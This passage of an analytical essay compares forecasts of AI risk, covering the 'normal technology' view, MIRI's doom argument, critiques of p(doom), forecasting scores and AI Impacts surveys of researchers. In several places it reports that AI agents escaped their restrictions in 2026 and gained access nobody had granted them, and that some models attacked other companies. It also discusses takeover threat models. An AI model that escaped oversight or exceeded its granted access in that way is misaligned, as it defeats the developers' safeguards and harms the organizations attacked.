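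Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asks whether AI is normal and accepts about half of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. According to their reply, he agrees that the effects on work have been slow, citing average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that looked easy to automate. He is much more worried about AI's use in cyberattacks and biological weapons, and about dangerous abilities that surprise even its developers.

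They answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They wrote that automated tools had been finding software flaws on a superhuman scale for years before that year's advances in hacking. Anyone could download these tools, which ended up helping defenders more than attackers, so they saw language models as adding to something society had already absorbed.

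But Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that AI might again upset the balance between attackers and defenders, as happened in the early days of the internet, when 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. Keeping the best models away from attackers might help briefly, but they think freely available models are only months behind.

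They also acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI before doing harm. So slow diffusion limits AI's benefits more than its damage, and their confidence that AI won't cause a disaster has to come from their arguments about control and defense. Someone who accepts only the economic half of their argument, as Thompson does, should have a lopsided forecast, with paradise unlikely for decades and catastrophe still possible.

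Scott Alexander criticized the essay for hardly mentioning recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better design doesn't remove bottlenecks outside the AI. That is a good answer about clinical trials and laws, but it is less convincing about an AI that doesn't need permission. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander himself sees reasons for a long gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. One is that AIs may be superhuman at part of a skill and very bad at the rest, while genius requires every part.

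Alexander also disputes the idea that human forecasters are already about as good as forecasting can get. He says there is no reason evolution on the African savanna would have made people perfect at it. Narayanan and Kapoor think he missed the point, since they mean trained teams with computers and good data, whose abilities keep improving. But if AI did nearly all of such a team's work, its human members might add nothing, as people now add almost nothing to a chess program, and the team's success would then not show that people forecast well.

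oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and admits to sharing the wish. People's motives don't make the argument wrong, of course. A better objection is that gradual change can end anywhere. Horses lost their place in transport over several decades, but they still lost it.

### Two narrow forecasts with conditions attached

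Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would end in disaster. They think it is hard to predict whether anyone will build it, and MIRI's greatest hope is a worldwide ban that gives alignment research time to catch up. If you accept a 95% chance of disaster if somebody builds it, and think there is a 40% chance that people permanently stop first, your p(doom) is 0.6 × 95% = 57%, and much of the rest of your probability is on fairly ordinary futures. Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom) and, according to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, would rather people said what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

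Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast has conditions too. They describe what they consider "the median outcome" and give no probabilities, which they think have no sound basis for AI risk. A forecast of the median can leave a lot of probability on very different outcomes. They also write that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. Suppose someone gives their view 85% and the book's view 15%, and thinks disaster is 95% likely if the book's view is right. That person's p(doom) is at least 14%, so their overall forecast is not narrow, even though most of its probability is on a narrow view.

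They call the risk of catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could find out. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. Until research does the same for AI, a forecaster has to include the possibility that the risk is large.

The two forecasts also cover different periods. The essay describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what comes after it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say when superintelligence will arrive. AI could therefore be a normal technology for thirty years and then kill everyone without contradicting either forecast. The two sides disagree most sharply about whether "superintelligence" describes anything that could exist. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of it is incoherent,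 while MIRI expects AI progress to lead to it unless people stop that progress.

Both sides use the same kind of argument. MIRI lists many advantages, any of which could carry AI past humans, and Narayanan and Kapoor list many bottlenecks, any of which could slow it down. One serious bottleneck is enough to delay a useful product, so their list is persuasive about the economy. But an AI that wanted to take over would look for a route without bottlenecks, so MIRI's list is more relevant to takeover.

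### What would count against them

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is a critique of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, according to 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* The charge that the book's thesis is unfalsifiable has some force. The MIRI researcher says he wouldn't believe current models were aligned even if they seemed fine in every test. But Yudkowsky and colleagues cite the AI agents that escaped their restrictions in 2026 as support for their case. If those escapes make the book's thesis more likely, a year without escapes would have had to make it less likely, even if both effects are small.

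Better evidence against them would be a method that lets developers choose an AI's goals and then check them. It would have to keep working as models become much more capable, including when a model could misbehave without getting caught. Nobody has demonstrated such a method. Most current models behave well most of the time, which fits Bentham's Bulldog's view, but some have escaped and attacked other companies, which fits MIRI's. The claim that a misaligned superintelligence would defeat humanity remains untested, and testing it directly would be too dangerous.

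Bentham's Bulldog expects a near miss worse than Chernobyl before any AI takeover, and thinks people would react by shutting AI down. The escapes were only a small test of this part of the optimists' case, because they were much less serious than that and he had allowed for minor incidents that change nothing. But developers did go on to release more capable models, so anyone who hoped that small warnings would be enough should be less hopeful now.

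Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about diffusion is easier to test, because a sudden jump in productivity across the economy would count heavily against it. Axios reported that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of investment in AI infrastructure. But output per hour, which should rise if AI is doing people's work, was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years, so the claim has held up well so far.

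The essay also made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. AFP reported that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on a separate set of questions. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 a little over a year earlier.

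The prediction has barely held so far. If people are already near the limit of what anyone can foresee, the bots should level off close to the professional team, but if Alexander is right, they should soon pull clearly ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, which is much harder to test ethically.

Their claim about control held up less well in 2026. They expected AI to get access to important systems step by step, as it proved reliable, and they argued that risks come when people deploy AI, not while they develop it. The agents that escaped inside OpenAI gained access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an agent working inside a company is already deployed, and that better monitoring and security would have stopped it. But the safeguards failed at a leading developer, which had strong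 reasons to want them to work.

Narayanan and Kapoor say the forecast in "AI as Normal Technology" is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near it, and they said a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their view. These claims are consistent only if the breakthrough leaves people in the loop. OpenAI and Christiano now expect AI to fully automate AI research within a few years at most. If that happens and drug trials, factories and governments still set the pace, the forecast will have passed its hardest test. MIRI would say that humanity had by then built the kind of AI that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns about.

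## The case against putting numbers on these outcomes

Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities for their own forecast of ordinary change, and they think governments should not rely on other people's probabilities of extinction. They argued this in 2024 in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In 2026, when p(doom) was widely covered in the news, they reposted it as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. The new introduction makes clear that they generally favor using numbers, and Narayanan advises a project that collects experts' forecasts about AI. They also accept that a one-off event can have a probability, but they argue that nobody has a good way to estimate the probability of extinction from AI.

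Critics of these probabilities worry that governments might use them to justify costly laws, such as limits on AI models that anyone can download. People are free to ignore a forecast until a law is based on it. The critics think a state that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that it shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

The public may also assume that a number is based on more evidence than it is. Most probabilities that people hear from experts, such as the chance of rain or the odds of surviving an operation, come from data and a known procedure. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, points out that when a researcher at an AI company puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 20%, listeners will assume the same about that figure. If your financial adviser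 said your savings had a 0.05% chance of being wiped out and later admitted to guessing, you would probably be angry, even if the guess was sincere.

### Where a probability could come from

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. One is to count similar past cases, called a reference class, as a car insurer does with similar drivers. Choosing a reference class takes judgment, because the insurer could look at drivers in your city, of your age or with your kind of car. The choice might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can accept.

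The choice of which past events to compare with matters more in politics. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasters, notes that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence or whether people would lose control of it.

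A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory, as with asteroid impacts. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, so they can estimate how rare large ones are, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin farming worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some models estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs, but they rely on shaky guesses about the brain and don't address loss of control.

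Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster has only personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but a high estimate of extinction risk among the experts was still at least 100 times a low estimate among the forecasters. The reasons they wrote down were mostly speculation. In one scenario, an AI cools the Earth to make computers run faster and accidentally wipes out humanity.

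Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the lack of past cases is a matter of degree. The AI agents that escaped their restrictions in 2026 are a few cases of something close to loss of control, so forecasters have a little more evidence than they did in 2024. But a handful of incidents that people survived easily is far less evidence than thousands of asteroid strikes.

### What a track record can show

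A forecaster who can't explain a number might still ask people to trust it because their earlier forecasts were good. Two scores are commonly used to check past forecasts. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower is better. Someone who said there was a 70% chance of rain gets a logarithmic score of −0.36 and a Brier score of 0.09 if it rains, and −1.20 and 0.49 if it stays dry.

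Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. These probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so G reports a one-in-a-million danger as 1%. F is the better forecaster, but it would take an enormous number of forecasts to tell this from their scores.

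F and G are equally accurate on the 99% of events with a true probability of at least 1%. On the remaining 1%, G's logarithmic score is worse by about 0.0025 on average, which is a gap of only 0.000025 across all events. On the Brier score the gap is about 0.0000003. Luck has a far larger effect on the score of a single forecast, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 on the logarithmic score and 0.2 on the Brier score. Averaging reduces this effect only in proportion to the square root of the number of forecasts, so 100 times as many forecasts cut it to a tenth.

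Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F would need on the order of 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G on the logarithmic score, and a trillion on the Brier score. Their method is rough, and a fuller calculation gives about two billion and two trillion, respectively. Either way, no one will ever make that many forecasts. They conclude that a habit of overestimating very small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

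That is too strong, because the numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so one of them may get luckier questions. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough on either score. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A forecaster who exaggerates wildly is even easier to catch. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated dangers and none of them happens. If 1% was right, the chance of none happening was only about 5%.

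So a test is possible, but it needs hundreds of rare events that resemble the one people care about and whose outcomes are known, and again there is no such reference class. As Narayanan and Kapoor say, if someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, the record wouldn't make you believe it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by the research organization RAND, points out that AGI hasn't arrived, so no forecast of its arrival has been right yet. It cites an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts'.

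Harford sees some hope in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook because it also covers smaller disasters. If the AI forecasters exaggerate those, we should find out within a few years. That would be useful to know, though an AI planning to take over might not cause any smaller disasters first.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high, partly because the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. Forecasting 1% when the true chance is one in a million lowers a forecaster's average score by 0.01, while forecasting one in a million when the true chance is 1% lowers it by about 0.08. Someone who forecasts 0% for an event that then happens gets a score of minus infinity. They think a forecaster with a wide range in mind will therefore report the higher end.

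But the score rewards forecasters for reporting the mean of their estimates, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain in a footnote. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The median is 1%, but reporting the mean, 3.7%, earns the best expected score. Narayanan and Kapoor think the median may be closer to what we usually mean by a belief. For a decision, though, the mean is the right figure, for the same reason that it was right for the passenger boarding one of two ferries, so rewarding it doesn't inflate the risk.

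### Scattered predictions and the people who make them

The philosopher Carissa Véliz, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, writes in her book *Prophecy* (2026) that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She compares two sets of forecasts. In 2023, nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe kills most of humanity by 2200. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster, a person with a measured record of very accurate predictions, gave a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of this century.

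The two groups answered different questions, since one group's question covered an extra century and included outcomes that some people survive. That probably explains only a small part of the gap between their estimates. A better objection is that experts can disagree because nobody knows anything or because some of them know more than others, and their estimates would look equally scattered either way. Véliz seems to believe a bit of both, since she says the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which she couldn't judge if she knew nothing about the question.

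Her case also rests on the effects of predictions. In a story from *Prophecy* that Harford recounts, an astrologer correctly predicted the death of a lady at the court of Louis XI of France. The king decided to have him killed, but first asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, which saved his life.

Predictions about technology can also be self-fulfilling. RAND gives the example of Moore's Law, an observation about the progress of computer chips that the industry turned into a schedule. Companies kept to it because they believed they would otherwise fall behind. According to The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*, Véliz thinks a tech executive who predicts that AI will soon do your job is really giving an order, which works if enough people obey. She suggests relying on preparation instead of prediction.

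Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, recommends asking who made a prediction, who gains if people believe it, and what data it came from. These are good questions to ask when, for example, an executive whose company is about to sell shares gives a p(doom) of 10%. But the answers can only show that the number is a poor guide to the risk, which could still be 10% or higher. Alarming predictions may also turn out false because people took precautions in response to them.

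### Cowen's plunge and Alexander's reply

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody can predict the longer-term effects of AI, just as nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels had much idea of what they would bring. He recommends "radical agnosticism" and considers every specific future, including extinction, pretty unlikely. He thinks people who argue about the future for long enough will talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is much easier to describe than a coherent world. He supports work on alignment, and has funded some, but he thinks we should "take the plunge" with AI.

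Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander couldn't find a strong version of the argument, so he considered three possible versions, using the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

Perhaps Cowen means that things rarely kill all of humanity, so we should assume a low risk unless there is strong evidence against it. But no starship has ever come before, so there is no past rate to start from. With AI, an optimist can say that none of the hundred major inventions since farming began has killed everyone, while a pessimist can say that a more intelligent species has followed a less intelligent one about a dozen times and wiped it out every time. The risk is about 0% or about 100%, depending on which reference class you choose.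 Narayanan and Kapoor would agree, and would take this as a reason to trust neither figure.

Or Cowen may mean that there are many possible futures and extinction is only one of them. The aliens might want to trade, study us, convert us to their religion or colonize Venus, and anyone who thinks of 99 such stories could put the chance of their killing us at 1%. Thinking of another hundred would halve the estimate without changing the danger. This is the same problem as giving equal chances to the boxes on a form. Finally, Cowen may mean that a risk counts as zero until someone proves it. Alexander compares this to doctors saying early in the coronavirus pandemic that there was no evidence the virus spread between people, when nobody had studied it yet.

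Alexander's own rule, that you should give 50% to any statement you are totally uncertain about, isn't much better. Someone totally uncertain whether AI will bring extinction, paradise or neither would have to give each one 50%, which adds up to 150%. Total uncertainty doesn't imply a high probability or a low one. Alexander reached his figure at the time, 33%, by thinking about the question, and has since lowered it to 20%.

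He also doesn't address Cowen's best point, which is that we can't keep things as they are. Asking whether you would board a plane that might not land safely assumes you could stay at the airport. If Cowen is right that the long quiet period Americans have lived through is ending anyway, and that AI could help with other existential risks, then being cautious about AI is also risky.

But then he has to compare the gambles. He says that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, that international cooperation isn't possible, and that waiting would leave us with a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. These are all predictions about the medium term, which he says nobody can make. Alexander now gives a 40% chance to the US and China agreeing on a good pause in AI development, so the claim that cooperation isn't possible especially needs an argument.

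### Ranges of probability

People who distrust single numbers can still use probability by giving a range, such as a 1% to 30% risk of catastrophe, and refusing to be more exact. Unlike someone who gives an ordinary wide distribution, they don't say which values inside the range are more likely. They then check whether an option is best at every value in the range.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units. A government can do nothing, set up inspections that cost 0.2 units and halve the risk, or impose a long ban that costs 8 units in lost benefits and removes the risk completely. These are the expected costs:

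| Policy | If the risk is 1% | If it is 10% | If it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Inspections | 0.7 | 5.2 | 15.2 |
| Long ban | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Inspections are better than doing nothing at every value in the range, so people can agree on them without agreeing on the risk. The range doesn't settle whether to impose the ban, which beats inspections only if the risk is above 15.6%. One cautious rule is to choose the option with the lowest worst-case cost. This favors the ban, which has a worst-case cost of 8, compared with 15.2 for inspections. But the result depends only on the top of the range. If the top were 10% instead of 30%, the same rule would favor inspections, so the government has to defend the number at the top, which nobody has measured either.

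### Scenarios and plans that hold up

Scenario planning doesn't use probabilities. Planners describe several very different futures in detail and ask what they would do in each. Harford thinks the mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast demand for computing power should have thrown away its graphs and hired a science-fiction writer.

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* advises the US government to plan for AGI the way military planners plan for war. They plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and they pick scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and would take a lot of preparation. The report recommends giving most attention to the scenarios people are least prepared for, and warns against planning for a future because it is comfortable and seems probable. Plans made for a hard scenario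 are often useful in an easier one.

RAND then looks for actions that do reasonably well whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. These include hiring technical experts, building the ability to test AI systems, tracking what the systems can do, and setting up international forums. The value of other policies depends on the date. Strict safety rules now make sense if transformative AI is coming soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it isn't. For these policies, RAND recommends deciding in advance what should make a government reconsider, such as AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. If OpenAI's forecast of full automation within 18 months is right, governments don't have long to decide.

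Preparing too much also has drawbacks. Badly designed rules can favor large companies that can afford lawyers, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued because of them. RAND notes that people can justify almost any amount of spending on safety by pointing to a catastrophe. It also admits that many of the preparations it recommends may not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right. So a plan that does acceptably in most scenarios can still fail in the one where the most is at stake.

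### What happens to the weights

Everyone who makes a decision gives the possible outcomes some weight, whether or not they write it down. The government with three options can choose inspections over the ban and refuse to discuss p(doom). But if it accepts the costs in the table, it is acting as if the risk is below 15.6%, which a citizen can work out with simple arithmetic.

Scenario planning also relies on judgments of probability. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion, and RAND leaves it out of its scenarios, because both think it is too unlikely. Calling a scenario plausible means putting its probability above some threshold. This is still an improvement on p(doom), because people agree more easily about whether a scenario passes a threshold than about its probability. Someone who thinks extinction has a 2% chance and someone who thinks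 it has a 50% chance can both call it plausible and start preparing. But they will need to narrow their disagreement when choosing between a cheap precaution and a very expensive one.

Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should choose policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They say governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. A reader asked how they know restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it, and whether policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Inspections would nearly pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test, since they are worthwhile at any risk above 0.4%, but if the risk is 30%, they would remove only half of it.

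Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to take away people's freedom. That is a respectable political principle that doesn't depend on any forecast, but it treats building the technology as the neutral choice. Véliz, a critic of p(doom), told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk aren't the ones making the decisions. Someone who could die in a disaster they never agreed to risk might reasonably want the developers to justify a number as well.

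Another reader raised an objection that is harder to answer, which is that it is often unclear what precautions a p(doom) is based on. The chance that a large asteroid hits the Earth depends on whether we would try to deflect it. If we were sure of succeeding, the risk would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason. With asteroids, we can instead estimate the risk if nobody did anything. We can't do the same with AI, because companies need products that do what customers want, so nobody can build it without doing some work on safety.

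RAND says a decision-maker can learn very little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular action would change the 20%. This is a good reason to give more numbers instead of none, and RAND recommends forecasting the same event under different policies. Alexander does this when he gives one figure that counts the chance of a pause and another that doesn't. The estimates are still guesses, but a government choosing between two policies needs to know how much the risk differs between them, and two forecasters who disagree about the total risk may agree about that difference.

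People may also refuse to think about a number to avoid what would follow from it. Gowers admits he used to resist reading about extinction risk because he feared the responsibilities it might bring. He wondered how he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years and didn't make a big effort to reduce it. He has since read a good deal but is still far too uncertain to argue for any particular position.

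## What experts say when asked for the whole range

Gowers's forecast is wide because he is unsure, but a panel's pooled forecast can be equally wide just because the experts disagree. Many polls about AI can't distinguish the two cases.

In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews ran a poll of this kind, asking 103 AI researchers what long-run effect they expected AI to have on humanity. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5% expected a very good or fairly good effect, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. A researcher who thinks a good outcome is slightly more likely than extinction gives the same answer as one who has never worried about AI. The percentages therefore measure disagreement among the researchers, not how unsure each one is.

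### What 2,778 researchers wrote down

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, asked researchers to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". Grace and colleagues published the results in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2025. On average, researchers gave 9% to "extremely bad". The median was 5%, and only one researcher in ten gave it 25% or more. The 9% is an average of probabilities, most of them from people who expected a different outcome, whereas the 9.7% in the Cybernews poll is a share of people.

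Of the researchers, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. That is fairly weak evidence of wide forecasts, since "some" could mean 1%. However, of the 68.3% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48.4% gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 58.6% gave at least 5% to extremely good ones.

About 33% of all the researchers (68.3% × 48.4%) were optimists who put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 5% or more. In total, 57.8% of researchers gave it that much, so optimists made up more than half of this group, contrary to the impression given by public debate. AI Impacts summed up the pattern as "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together". "Usually" is a little strong, because it depends on how much probability counts as a concern, but the two are often found together.

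The remaining 36% gave zero to at least one extreme, which literally means that the outcome is impossible. Some of them probably meant only that it was too unlikely to give a full percentage point, so a few may be less sure than their answers suggest.

Forecasts were less extreme in 2023 than in 2022, even though researchers expected powerful AI sooner. The average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers giving it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The pooled forecast of when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier. Part of these changes may be due to who answered, since AI Impacts had expanded its survey from two publication venues to six.

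Researchers had asked experts this question before AI Impacts' surveys. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the experts they polled put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome at about one in three. The experts also gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, close to what AI Impacts' respondents said years later.

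### How much of the risk figure is disagreement

Grace and colleagues also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each researcher answered one of three versions of the question. Researchers gave higher probabilities here than when asked about the five outcomes, averaging 16.2% on the most general version.

They also published the standard deviation of the answers, so we can split the pooled variance into disagreement between researchers and each researcher's own uncertainty. The average answer was 16.2%, which gives a pooled variance of 0.162 × 0.838 = 0.136. The standard deviation was 23 percentage points, so disagreement contributes 0.23² = 0.053, or 39% of the total. The other 61% is the researchers' own uncertainty.

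| What the question asked about | Average answer | Standard deviation between people | Share from disagreement | Share from personal uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 16.2% | 23 points | 39% | 61% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 19.4% | 26 points | 43% | 57% |
| The same, within 100 years | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 40% | 60% |

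If every researcher had been certain, with 16.2% of them sure of disaster and the rest sure of survival, the standard deviation of their estimates would have been 37 points. The width of the pooled forecast therefore comes partly from individual researchers' own uncertainty, though disagreement between them still accounts for a lot of it. High estimates pull the average to more than three times the median of 5%, so a typical researcher in 2023 was considerably surer of survival than the average suggests.

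AI models' answers to the same question varied much less. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected answers from 241 models built by 33 developers. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. If the answers form roughly a bell curve, disagreement makes up less than 2% of their pooled variance. The rest is about the same uncertainty that a person expresses by answering 10%. The models have probably learned from much the same text, some of it about surveys like this one, so their agreement is poor evidence that 10% is right.

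### Who answered, and with how much thought

Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey took part. Critics suspected that those who replied already feared AI. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives good reasons to doubt this. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, AI Impacts paid people to take part, and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Even if the 5% who dropped out were the least worried in the sample, the median would still be 5%.

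Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, so worried specialists can't be the cause of the headline figure. The result is less reassuring about the quality of the answers, because people who had hardly considered the subject gave the same number as everyone else. Grace calls the estimates rough, and thinks they are a better reason for careful analysis than for acting on the exact figures.

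Other answers also seem hasty. The median researcher gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions two years after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, thinks this makes no sense, because if a machine with an entirely different design beats people at everything, it is unlikely to beat them only slightly. He also complains that the probabilities researchers gave for AI systems in 2043 are inconsistent with each other. The survey takes about 15 minutes, and few people can build a consistent distribution in that time.

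The haste of these answers matters more for how accurate the forecasts are than for how wide they are. A researcher who gives 5% to extinction and 20% to paradise might change both numbers on reflection, but she would have to change them a lot to end up with a narrow forecast. Other answers also suggest real uncertainty. When Grace and colleagues described an argument that AI could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct, as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

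Researchers seem only partly aware of how much they disagree. When asked how much their view of when machines would outperform people differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot", although the dates they gave varied greatly. If Ord is right that disagreement among capable people is a reason to widen your forecast, many of these researchers' forecasts were too narrow.

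### The next round

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian outlet Portfolio reports many of the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The table shows these next to the 2023 results.

| | Autumn 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of invited researchers who responded | 15% | 10% |
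| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 2042 |
| Median chance of extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Average chance of extinction or disempowerment | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Would be most optimistic with faster AI progress | 38% | 34% |
| Would be most optimistic with slower AI progress | 35% | 34% |
| Of these, with much slower progress | 5% | 9% |
| Want more priority for safety research | 70% | 72% |

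Although the median doubled, the average rose by only about two points. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of researchers gave a 10% chance or more, depending on the version of the question, so a small shift in opinion was enough to move the median from one round number to the next. In 2024, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Still, the typical researcher became less sure of survival, and researchers probably disagreed more. The quartiles Hanania cited, 1% and 25%, come from December 2024 and are 24 points apart, compared with 19 points in 2023.

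These answers are weak evidence of what experts think in 2026. They date from before AI agents escaped inside OpenAI, and they leave out many of the people closest to the most advanced models, because AI Impacts invites researchers who publish and the leading companies now publish less. Extinction was also not most respondents' main worry. According to Portfolio, 83% thought that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey of over 4,000 researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Those results are compatible with a median of 10%, since someone can think a disaster fairly unlikely and worry more about deepfakes.

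AI Impacts collects something close to a whole distribution over arrival dates from each person. Half the respondents name the years by which they would give an event a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, which directly gives their 80% interval. The rest give probabilities for fixed dates. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's three points and average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgment. Three points give little information about what happens after the last one, so the analyst's choice of curve partly determines how long a tail a person appears to believe in. Even so, the timing questions separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement within the group better than any poll that asks for a single date.

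### Economists asked about growth

Economists have produced the most carefully designed forecasts of AI's effects, but for a much smaller part of the range. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. They described three levels of AI ability that the world might reach by 2030:

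- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, and does half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI does nearly all freelance programming jobs of five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and finishes years of research in months or days.

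On average, the economists gave these scenarios 39%, 47% and 14%. So they thought substantial progress was likely, but the median forecast for annual growth was only 2.5% in each of the five groups. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The economists pointed to slow adoption, an aging population and the history of earlier technologies.

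The economists' forecasts were more spread out when Karger and colleagues told them to assume the rapid scenario. They then expected 3.5% growth in 2050, with 55% of adults working or looking for work, down from 62% today, and the richest tenth of households owning 80% of all wealth. The 90th percentile of their pooled forecast for growth was 8.43%, which would double the economy in under nine years. Their overall forecast is therefore rather narrow partly because they give little probability to the scenario they understand least.

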